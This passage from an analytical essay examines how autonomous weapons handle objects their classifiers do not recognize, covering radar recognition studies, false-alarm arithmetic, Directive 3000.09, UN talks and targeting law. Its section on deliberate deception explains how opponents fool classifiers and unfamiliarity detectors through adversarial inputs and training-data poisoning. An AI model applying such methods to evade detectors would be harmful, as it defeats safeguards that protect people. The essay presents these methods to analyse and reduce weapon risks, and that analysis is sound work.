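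*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of networks on radar images of military vehicles. The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into an image of the ground. They trained the networks to identify ten vehicles from simulated images with heavy artificial noise, then tested them on other images, including real ones from MSTAR, a public military collection from the 1990s.

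Their detector compares features with individual training examples, so it needs no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales every feature list to the same length and measures the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour. It then sets the threshold so that about 1 percent of the reference images lie beyond it. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its own nearest neighbour is farther away than that. The table gives the range across the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely:

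| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar (%) | Correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2 | 94–96 |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92 | 91–99 |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32 | 69–87 |
| Real, from about 30° elevation | 82–96 | 26–81 |
| Photographs of small objects | 100 | not applicable |
| Random noise | 100 | not applicable |

The detector rejected every household photograph and every patch of random noise, but a weapon needs little help with such inputs. Its flags poorly predicted whether the networks would misidentify vehicles. On the clean simulated images, it raised the most false alarms relative to the networks' errors, because the networks identified nearly all of those images correctly. Of the 1,345 real images from similar angles, it flagged 432 for the most accurate network, which had labeled about 336 of those correctly. The least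 accurate network misidentified 417 of the 1,345, and the detector failed to flag more than half of those errors.

The flags did contain some information about label errors, since about 48 percent of that weakest network's labels on flagged real images were wrong, compared with 24 percent on unflagged ones. Rainey and colleagues still concluded that their detector was not a good stand-in for checking whether a classifier can do its task. A designer who used it to hold fire when a label is unreliable would be relying on a signal that mostly measures whether the image is unusual. The experiment also held out no vehicle types, so it does not show how well the detector would catch an unfamiliar type of tank among familiar ones.

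Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, came closer to that problem by making gaps in a target library. The images came from ATRNet-STAR, a public radar set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. In each run, Shaya withheld ten types at the test angle, so the network learned those ten from only one other angle and the remaining 30 from both. Shaya rotated the groups until every type had been withheld once.

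When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified 9.0 percent of the images of withheld types and mislabeled 89.5 percent as one of the other 30 types. With a gap of 15 degrees, it identified 68.6 percent correctly and mislabeled 26.4 percent in this way. When all 40 types lacked images at the test angle, accuracy across the 45-degree gap was higher, at 22.4 percent, so adding those images for 30 types made the network worse at recognizing the other 10. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of the test angle as a sign that the vehicle must be one of the 30 it had been trained on at that angle.

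Shaya describes the results as confident misidentifications, but the published figures count only the labels, not the network's confidence in them. A confidence threshold might have caught some of these errors. The network also had no "unknown" option, so it would have given a known name to any vehicle missing from the library.

Shaya suggests a check that does not rely on the network. A radar operator always knows the angle of the image, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This seems useful for known vehicles seen from new directions, but it would not help with a vehicle missing from the library, since there would be no entry to compare.

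### Why no detector can catch everything new

More data and better networks should improve these results, but there are mathematical limits on what any detector can guarantee. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method of learning from familiar inputs alone can separate them from new ones in every case, even if the two never overlap.

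The gun example shows roughly why. The gun's training data might contain no object with 6-metre wings flying at 25 metres per second. Such objects might be a rare kind of attack drone that the engineers' sample missed, or they might all be ultralights. The training data would be the same either way, so the software would build the same detector, which would be wrong in one of the cases. Collecting more data settles some of these questions, but others always remain unless the engineers make an assumption about what new objects look like.

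One workable assumption is that every new input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will flag every new input, and its false alarm rate on familiar inputs will approach zero as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need to bring that rate down to a given level. Otherwise, the rate still approaches zero, but they can't know in advance how many examples it will take.

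Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. It applies when the possible situations include every way of splitting arbitrarily large groups of inputs into familiar and new, with any probability distribution over those inputs. No fixed number of training examples is then enough for all of those situations. Fang and Li had earlier proved impossibility theorems for several settings in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), and noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

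Detectors may still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between the familiar and the new. For a weapon, the argument depends on whether that gap exists. There is probably a gap between a tank and a cow, but there may not be one between an attack drone and an ultralight with a similar engine. An enemy who builds a decoy is also trying to close the gap.

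### Twenty new objects among a thousand

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when new objects are rare. For example, a monitor might flag 95 percent of new objects and 5 percent of familiar ones. If it checks 1,000 objects, 20 of which are new, it flags 19 of the new objects and 49 of the 980 familiar ones. Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct, and the monitor misses one new object.

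The default response therefore applies mostly to familiar objects, and it does not apply to the new object that the monitor missed. If the default is to hold fire, the gun holds fire on 49 objects that it might have labelled correctly, some of which may be attacking. If the default is to ask an operator, the operator gets 68 requests, 49 of them about familiar objects. If the default is to fire in defence, the gun may fire on any of the 68 objects, including any friendly aircraft among the 49.

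The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common new objects are. Researchers often test detectors on artificial mixtures, such as the equal numbers of familiar and new images in *ProtoGCD* (2025). On 500 of each, a monitor that flags 95 percent of new objects and 5 percent of familiar ones would raise 500 flags, of which 475, or 95 percent, would be correct. With 100 new objects among 100,000, it would raise 5,090 flags, of which 95, or less than 2 percent, would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases. For rare new inputs, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also using a precision-recall measure, which reflects the share of flags that are correct.

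This monitor is also much better than the methods in the photograph tests. In those tests, the energy score accepted about half of the new images when its threshold was set to accept 95 percent of the familiar ones. At those rates, the energy score would flag the same 49 familiar objects but only about 10 of the 20 new ones.

False alarms can become much more frequent in the field. Rainey and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1 percent of reference images, and the detector then flagged 16 to 32 percent of real images of the same vehicles. If dust or a change of season raised the example's false-alarm rate from 5 to 30 percent, the monitor would flag 294 familiar objects along with the 19 new ones. A gun that holds fire whenever its monitor flags an object would then be unable to engage almost a third of ordinary targets. Runtime assurance whose monitor relies on such a detector would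 likewise keep handing control to the backup.

The 95 percent figure is also an average, and misses may not be spread evenly. New objects often arrive in batches. If the monitor misses one drone of a new model, it will probably miss most of the others because they look alike. It might catch 95 percent of new objects over a year and still miss all 40 drones of an unfamiliar model that appear on one night.

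The right threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error, which the detector does not measure. Adding a different kind of sensor can help more than moving the threshold. If a transponder receiver could clear 40 of the 49 familiar objects and none of the new ones, the operator would have 28 cases to review, 19 of them new, though the extra check would take time.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar situations

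All of these methods compute a score from the sensor data about an object, so two situations that produce the same image get the same score. A tank looks the same the day after its capture, and it looks the same when it has broken down and a recovery crew is towing it home. A detector can correctly classify the tank as familiar in both cases, but the decision to attack depends on who now controls it and whether it can still fight.

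Using a wider image does not necessarily fix this. Shaya's experiments show that networks already use an object's surroundings, but as an unhelpful shortcut to identifying it. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in each MSTAR image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle was distinctive.

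The shortcut becomes harmful when the scene changes. Shaya trained a network on two simple ATRNet-STAR scenes. It identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent in three cluttered scenes that were not in its training data. Removing the background raised accuracy in the cluttered scenes to 30.8 percent. SARATR-X, a larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more in the familiar scenes and did not solve the problem in the new ones.

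Hughes, a legal researcher, argues that deep-learning algorithms cannot comprehend context and may appear to work as intended when they do not. In the background experiments, for example, anyone who saw only the near-perfect MSTAR scores would have assumed that the network was recognizing vehicles.

For a system to detect unfamiliar situations, designers have to give it information from outside the image. It could check whether friendly units have reported entering the area, how old the target report is, or whether a ceasefire has begun. Each check relies on information that someone has to record and keep up to date, so that information can have gaps. Nobody can list every circumstance that would make a familiar target unlawful or pointless to attack.

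### Deliberate deception

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or built to make a classifier fail. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe experiments in which slight changes to images led networks to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign so slightly that people could hardly notice, and a vision system classified it as a 30-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. A person would not have made these mistakes, which is partly why Amoroso and colleagues want human operators to remain as a fail-safe.

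Unfamiliarity detectors offer limited protection because an opponent can try to fool both the detector and the classifier. An opponent who learns which objects the detector misses can send only those.

Opponents can also interfere before the weapon reaches the field by corrupting the data that the system learns from, which is called poisoning. Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patch existed for either poisoning or altered inputs, since both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. Poisoning could particularly affect distance-based detectors, because they classify an input as familiar if it lies close to the training examples. If an attacker has planted examples among the training data, the detector will treat similar objects as familiar.

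An opponent may sometimes want to trigger the detector. If the system holds fire on unfamiliar inputs by default, an attack drone is safer if it looks unfamiliar. If the default is to fire, an opponent could try to make friendly aircraft look unfamiliar so that the defenders' own gun shoots at them. A more sensitive detector makes both tactics easier.

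## What military doctrine tells a system to do

Flagging an unfamiliar input is useful only if someone has decided what the weapon does next. For American weapons, that decision must comply with Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed services, but it is not law. A deputy secretary of defense approved the current text in January 2023, and a successor could replace it.

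The directive has no rule for an object that a weapon does not recognize. Its closest provision is the termination clause, which requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain an operator's input if it cannot finish the engagement as intended. Whether that clause covers the ultralight flying towards the base depends mostly on what the gun's commander wrote down beforehand.

### What triggers the termination clause

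Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the directive covers. Testing, training and doctrine must together "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Paragraph 4.1.c.(2) repeats the clause almost word for word, in a list of things that senior officials verify before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development. The directive does not cover mines, so it excludes the self-deactivating mine, which is probably the most fail-safe weapon of all.

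The clause is therefore triggered when the system fails to stay within set limits on time and place. Suppose the base commander allows the gun to fire until 6 a.m., at objects within 3 kilometres, and only towards the east. At 2 a.m. the ultralight is 2 kilometres to the east, and its highest score is 45, for "attack drone". No label fits the object, but the clause isn't triggered because both limits are met.

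The phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" may close the gap. If the commander has also ordered the gun to fire only at objects that score at least 90 as attack drones, the gun cannot complete an engagement with the ultralight within that order, and the clause applies. This seems a fair reading, and the drafters may well have had such limits in mind. But it works only if someone has set a recognition limit, which the clause does not require.

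| Situation at the base | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| The permitted firing time ends while the gun is tracking a drone | Yes |
| The drone flies out of the permitted sector | Yes |
| No label reaches 90, and the commander has made 90 a condition of firing | Yes, on a fair reading |
| No label reaches 90, and nobody has set such a condition | Unclear |
| The ultralight scores 96 as an attack drone | The gun detects nothing that would trigger it |

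The last row is a case of confident misrecognition. Shooting the ultralight would clearly go against the commander's intentions, so in one sense the gun would fail to meet the clause, even though its software never triggers the fallback.

When the clause is triggered, the weapon must either stop or wait for an operator's input. It may not continue its last task or fire in defence before the operator responds. The clause does not rank the two responses or limit how long the weapon may wait. Because the weapon must *obtain* input, an unanswered request is not enough, and a weapon whose link has failed must stay stopped.

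If the gun's firing time runs out at 6 a.m. with a drone 500 metres away, holding fire could be fatal, but the clause requires it unless an operator extends the time within seconds. The commander can avoid this by allowing fire until noon, but looser limits also make the clause less likely to stop a mistaken engagement.

The directive also does not define "engagement", so programme offices have to consult the Pentagon's safety guides on how a missile already in flight should terminate an engagement.

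### What the directive means by minimizing failure

The glossary defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or any inability of a system to perform as its designers intended. The listed causes include situations that nobody anticipated, so an encounter with an ultralight can lead to a failure even if every part of the gun works.

The definition's last sentence accepts a tradeoff between the two kinds of error, since programmes need only reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An invented example shows how much this leaves open. In one year, 1,000 attack drones and 20 stray civilian aircraft approach the base:

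| Setting | Civilian aircraft attacked | Attack drones let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at scores of 90 or more | 4 | 50 |
| Fire at scores of 99 or more | 1 | 200 |
| Never fire | 0 | 1,000 |

The last sentence of the definition means that nobody has to choose the bottom row. If officials find four attacks on civilian aircraft acceptable and can tolerate 200 drones getting through, both of the other settings pass, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. The directive contains no numbers, but it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that numbers were expected to come later.

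The definition also covers the two kinds of error differently. A gun that lets an attacker through has failed to perform as intended, so a missed threat can count as a failure. But programmes measure how well they minimize failure in terms of unintended engagements, and missed threats are included only through "mission objectives". People can stress the first half of the sentence to argue for a cautious weapon, or the second half to argue for an aggressive one.

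### Risks to non-targets, and corrections after the event

One test in the directive is more relevant to the ultralight's case. Before formal development, reviewers must verify that a weapon's design and concept of employment together account for "risks to non-targets". Unlike the termination clause, this test does not depend on the weapon detecting anything, because a civilian aircraft is a non-target even if the software has no class for it.

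The directive's non-targets test is a question for reviewers and does not prescribe what the weapon should do. A programme could satisfy it with a better sensor, or with a rule that crews turn off automatic fire when civilian aircraft are likely to be nearby. The test does not favour a design change like the sensor over a procedure like the rule, but the directive also requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that ranks procedures among the weakest remedies.

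The directive's other provisions on unfamiliar conditions assign duties to institutions. The military services must monitor whether the environment has changed enough to require new tests. If a system uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Before a system is fielded, reviewers check for a monitoring regime that covers changes in "data inputs", which is close to what engineers call distribution shift.

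The monitoring and reprogramming rules are sensible for a war in which new drone models keep appearing, but they take days or months to work. Suppose a new model first attacks on Monday and engineers send out a revised classifier on Thursday. Until then, the crew depends on the gun's default response, which the rules don't specify.

Frequent updates also make it unclear when a modified weapon needs a new senior review. The directive requires one if the weapon's algorithms, intended targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, enough to fall outside the scope of the approval. Adding one drone to a library probably does not meet that test, but fifty weekly updates together might, and the directive does not explain how to assess their combined effect.

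The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, have a similar limit. Under the "reliable" principle, AI must have well-defined uses and programmes must test its safety "within those defined uses", but an unrecognized input often falls outside them.

The "governable" principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This safeguard depends on someone observing the behaviour. If the gun misidentifies the ultralight with high confidence, the first clear sign of unintended behaviour may be the shot itself, and deactivating the gun would then protect only later pilots.

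### Exempt defensive weapons and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons need two senior approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the head of acquisition joins them for the second.

The gun at the base would need neither. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment rather than people) if they provide local defence of a staffed installation, crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because people in those places can die if a weapon waits, and crews have used such guns for decades.

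But a weapon aimed at materiel can still kill people. A piloted aircraft is equipment with a person in it, so the ultralight seems to be a permitted target. The test for risks to non-targets appears only in the senior review, so no senior official has to apply it to this gun. The termination clause, the testing rules and the duty to conduct a legal review still apply. Someone must also document, before development and again before fielding, that the gun qualifies for the exemption.

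Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Unlike the exemption for staffed bases, it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, or the defence to be local. This broader scope is odd if defensive weapons are exempted to save lives. If a gun on an empty boat holds fire, the boat may be all that is lost, so there is usually more room for caution towards an unfamiliar object than when a gun is guarding a barracks. The drafters may simply have wanted to make it easier to protect drones.

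Weapons that do need senior review can avoid it through a waiver. In cases of urgent military need, any one of the senior officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the directive's approval requirement and its Section 4, which contains the review criteria. A waiver removes the test for risks to non-targets, which appears only in Section 4, but the termination clause still applies because it also appears in the policy section.

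### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. These are the differences that matter most for unrecognized inputs:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the termination clause | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| Operator input before continuing | The weapon must "seek" it | The weapon must "obtain" it |
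| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No such rule |
| Minimizing failure | No definition | Acceptable levels of unintended engagement while meeting mission objectives |
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages something nobody intended as a target | Force against such a thing, whether or not it does damage |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate test | Officials verify before formal development |
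| Waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the review |

The termination clause became broader, covering location as well as time. Under the 2012 wording, a search missile that drifted into the wrong valley could keep hunting as long as it had time left. The 2023 wording would require it to stop or obtain human input. The older text said "seek" rather than "obtain", so a weapon could arguably have complied by sending a request and then carrying on without an answer. The department also softened its standard of proof. In 2012 testing and training were to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, and since 2023 they need only give sufficient confidence. The new standard is more realistic, because no test programme can ensure how software behaves in every situation.

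The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement includes near misses. If the gun fires at the ultralight and misses, the shot counts, though it probably would not have under the 2012 definition because it damaged nothing. This gives engineers more cases to learn from, provided that crews report them.

The most important rule that the later version dropped concerned communications. In 2012, designers had to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, after losing its communications link, select and engage targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. This was the closest either version came to prescribing a default response. A machine can usually detect that it has lost its link, and the rule was clear that the weapon could then finish the approved task but could not start a new one.

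The 2023 directive drops the rule that semi-autonomous drones must be designed not to choose new targets when they lose contact, but its approval process preserves part of the rule's effect. A drone that begins choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Officials can therefore approve behavior that the earlier rule prohibited in every semi-autonomous drone. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide still advises against selecting new targets after an unexpected loss of contact, but a guide has less force than a directive.

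Jamming in Ukraine helps explain why a military might want this freedom. If a cheap transmitter can stop every drone from selecting targets, the enemy will switch it on. But without the rule, drones may meet unfamiliar objects just when no operator can look at them. The termination clause still applies to such a drone, but only if it reaches one of its limits, such as search area or time.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

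NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. Speed seems to have been the main concern that summer. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on June 8 that the president was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

No revised directive appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. The department may have revised it without releasing the new version. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but that notice need not be public.

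Readers of a new version should check where the termination clause appears. If the department cuts back Section 4 to speed up approvals and leaves the policy section alone, the clause will survive, but the test for risks to non-targets may disappear. Officials could also make a change that may be harder to spot, keeping the clause but exempting more weapons from review, so that reviewers check fewer designs for compliance with it.

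Pressure for speed has come from inside the Pentagon too. According to Vincent, Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons aimed to reform lengthy procedures for buying and fielding them. Many of these weapons probably already qualify for the directive's defensive exemption, so faster purchasing would leave less time for whatever checks remain.

The department is also creating an organization that the directive does not provide for. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have "service-like authorities" over drones and robots. The command is to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its planners were to consult Congress about acquisition powers by the end of 2026 and nominate a commander by January 7.

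The directive divides responsibilities by type of organization. The military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, must design weapons to minimize failures and must test them. Other combatant commanders' duties mostly concern how weapons are used. A new combatant command that also bought weapons would fit neither group well. The department would probably have to name it alongside Special Operations Command, or leave some doubt about who must make its weapons meet the termination clause.

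The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, presumably for the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act. The panel's approval does not bind the Pentagon. If the provisions become law, they will be harder to remove than anything in the directive, because a deputy secretary cannot waive a statute unless the statute allows it.

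### The Political Declaration, NATO and the United Kingdom

The language of disengaging and deactivating systems has spread beyond the United States. The Pentagon adopted its "governable" principle in February 2020. NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a very similar principle of governability, and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps to take when a system behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, repeats the idea as a safeguard states should put in place. Neither the strategy nor the declaration is legally binding.

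All these passages apply when somebody recognizes that a system's behaviour is unintended. None specifies a default response to unrecognized inputs. An object that matches none of a weapon's classes does not make the weapon misbehave. The weapon may work exactly as its engineers intended, but they planned no particular response to such an object.

Deactivation also does not suit every weapon. If a crew switches off a ship's defensive gun after it fires at a strange object, the ship may have no protection from a missile following that object.

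The British approach depends more on how a system enters service. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, implements five ethical principles from a 2022 policy paper. The reliability principle calls for systems that perform as expected within acceptable limits, and for regular review of those limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. The policy paper also calls for human involvement, suited to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

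The reference to new contexts is useful because it addresses unfamiliarity directly but, like the American monitoring rules, it requires people to reassess a system over time. None of the five principles specifies what a weapon should do in the four seconds after its classifier returns no acceptable label.

### The draft rules in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in a UN forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, produced a draft on December 18, 2025, under which states should ensure that people can switch these weapons off in good time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves.

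The "and/or" means that a weapon needs only one of the mechanisms to comply. A munition that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran low, even if it had already attacked the wrong vehicle. A weapon with an off switch and no self-destruct mechanism would also comply. The draft does not specify any event that should trigger either mechanism, so it has no default for unrecognized inputs.

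Some of its other measures may help more, because they work whether or not the weapon detects a problem. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage by itself, as well as the duration, area, and number of engagements. The American termination clause does not include a limit on the number of engagements, although a commander could add one as an operational constraint. If the base's gun may engage only three objects before an operator renews its permission, it can shoot at no more than three ultralights, however confident its classifier is. The drawback is that if 40 drones attack at once, an operator has to renew the permission 13 times.

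The draft also bars a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during a mission, unless a person intervenes. Some drone classifiers group unknown radio signals into possible new drone models. Under this rule, such a system could probably report a new group to its operator, but it could not add it to its target list.

Finally, the draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. A commander who expects many unfamiliar objects in an area may therefore have to decide before deployment to keep the weapon out, which makes its default response to them less important.

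The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists another version of the group's text from June 5, 2026, a draft final report from July 7 and a revision from September 3. The group's chair said, according to a UN transcript, that the group adopted the final report by consensus on September 4.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the July draft and indicates what had changed. The draft still prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. But it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

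The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction to targets that are military by nature, because the status of other objects can change. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A warship is much less likely to become civilian between launch and impact. Limiting weapons to such targets would reduce mistakes about familiar objects in changed circumstances, which detectors handle badly. It would do less to prevent misclassification. A gun restricted to attack drones, which are military by nature, would still fire at an ultralight that it labelled as an attack drone.

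The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It struggled to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. Such a ban would protect a surrendering soldier better than any default response to unrecognized inputs, because the default would not run if the system correctly identified the person as a soldier.

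In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the September report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening such negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

The conference ended on November 21 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that people could see it less positively.

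This forum is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on deactivation before 2028. Until then, the main constraints will be national policies such as Directive 3000.09 and the existing law of targeting, which has a rule for cases of doubt.

### Should the directive prescribe a default?

Defenders of the American approach point to the variety of weapons. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The same argument applies to defaults. A rule that every weapon must hold fire on unfamiliar objects would suit a missile searching for targets over farmland, but a new type of missile could sink a ship that followed the rule.

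Opponents of a public default for unrecognized inputs can argue that it would help an enemy who can make drones look unfamiliar, and that senior reviewers can instead decide the response for each weapon in private.

The critics' best reply is that this argument covers few weapons. The gun at the base is exempt from senior review, and a waiver can remove the review for others. For those weapons, the judgment that is supposed to replace a general rule may be no more than a programme office and a contractor choosing a threshold. The ICRC objects to flexibility more broadly. It wants any treaty to contain specific prohibitions, so that the text does more than restate existing law. Human Rights Watch also wants binding rules, which one government could not undo by changing its policy.

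A middle position is to amend the existing text. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. The same could be true of its treatment of unfamiliar inputs.

The defenders' case against a single default for all weapons is convincing, but it is much weaker against requiring each programme to choose its own. The department could require every programme to record what its weapon does when no label is good enough, explain why that response suits the weapon's mission, and test it. The record could stay classified, and the response could differ between a missile and a ship's gun. Programmes already have to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, so one more entry would add little work.

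Such a duty would have applied to the ultralight at 45 points, since an engineer would have had to decide how the gun should respond to it. It would have changed nothing at 96 points, where the pilot's safety depends on limits that apply whatever the label, such as the permitted sector, the hours of automatic fire and a cap on the number of engagements.

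## What the law of targeting requires in case of doubt

A deputy secretary of defense can change Directive 3000.09, but not the law of armed conflict. Its most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but the United States has not. The treaty's rule of doubt requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of that person's status, and a similar rule covers some objects.

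Military doctrine leaves open how a system should respond by default to anything it does not recognize, but these rules seem to require it to hold fire. That is roughly right for a weapon searching for targets, although the rule of doubt supports it less than it appears to. The legal case for holding fire is much weaker for a gun under attack.

### The treaty's rules as instructions for a machine

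Attackers may strike an object only if it is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and warships contribute by their nature. A hotel or a truck qualifies only while its location, purpose or use gives it military importance.

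Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". If in doubt, attackers must also presume under Article 52(3) that the enemy is not using a house, school or other object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" for military action. Article 57 requires people planning or ordering an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is lawful. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

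These duties bind people, but engineers could try to turn them into software:

| Article | Possible machine rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1), persons in doubt | Do not fire at a person unless the evidence of lawful-target status passes a set level | Status often depends on intentions, which sensors do not measure |
| 52(3), objects in doubt | Do not fire at a house, school or similar object unless the evidence of military use passes a set level | The software must first recognize the kind of object |
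| 57(2)(a)(i), verification | Before firing, make every further check that time and equipment allow | What is feasible changes from moment to moment |
| 57(2)(b), cancelling or suspending | Keep checking until impact, and abort if the target proves unlawful | The munition needs a sensor, an abort function and somewhere safe to fall |

A score that meets the firing threshold does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify a target. Suppose an object 3 kilometres from the base scores 91 as an attack drone, just enough for the gun to fire. At 25 metres per second it needs two minutes to arrive, so the crew has time to point a second camera at it or check for a transponder signal. Firing at once would probably breach the duty, despite the score. If the object were 200 metres away, the crew would have only eight seconds, and much less verification would be feasible.

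The duty to suspend an attack affects the design of the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and that a weapon without such controls needs a way to destroy or neutralize itself. Aurel Sari, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), cites the manufacturer's account that the Harpy drone breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. But this rule would not stop an attack on a radar that keeps transmitting beside a crowded clinic.

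### How much doubt counts

The argument for holding fire has two premises:

1. If attackers doubt whether a target is civilian, they must treat it as civilian.
2. An input that the system does not recognize is a case of doubt.

If both premises are true, the system must hold fire on every input it does not recognize. But states disagree about how much doubt the first premise requires.

An ICRC commentary from 1987 held that even "slight doubt" obliges attackers to seek more information. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. National positions differ, according to Sari. The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith.

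Suppose analysts think a truck is 70 percent likely to be carrying ammunition. The truck passes the Norwegian test, probably fails the French and Spanish tests, and needs further checking under the ICRC's commentary. A company selling the same gun to all three countries might have to set different thresholds.

Even one country may need several thresholds. Under the Norwegian manual, doubt is also weighed against the consequences of not attacking. Sari thinks it is misguided to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. If so, a gun that fires at a score of 90 points on a remote island might need to wait for 99 beside a civilian airfield.

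### The American change of 2023

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guidance for US forces, used to reject a presumption of civilian status in case of doubt. From 2015 it held that customary law, which binds states through practice they accept as obligatory, contained no such presumption. It argued that a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty in combat and could encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

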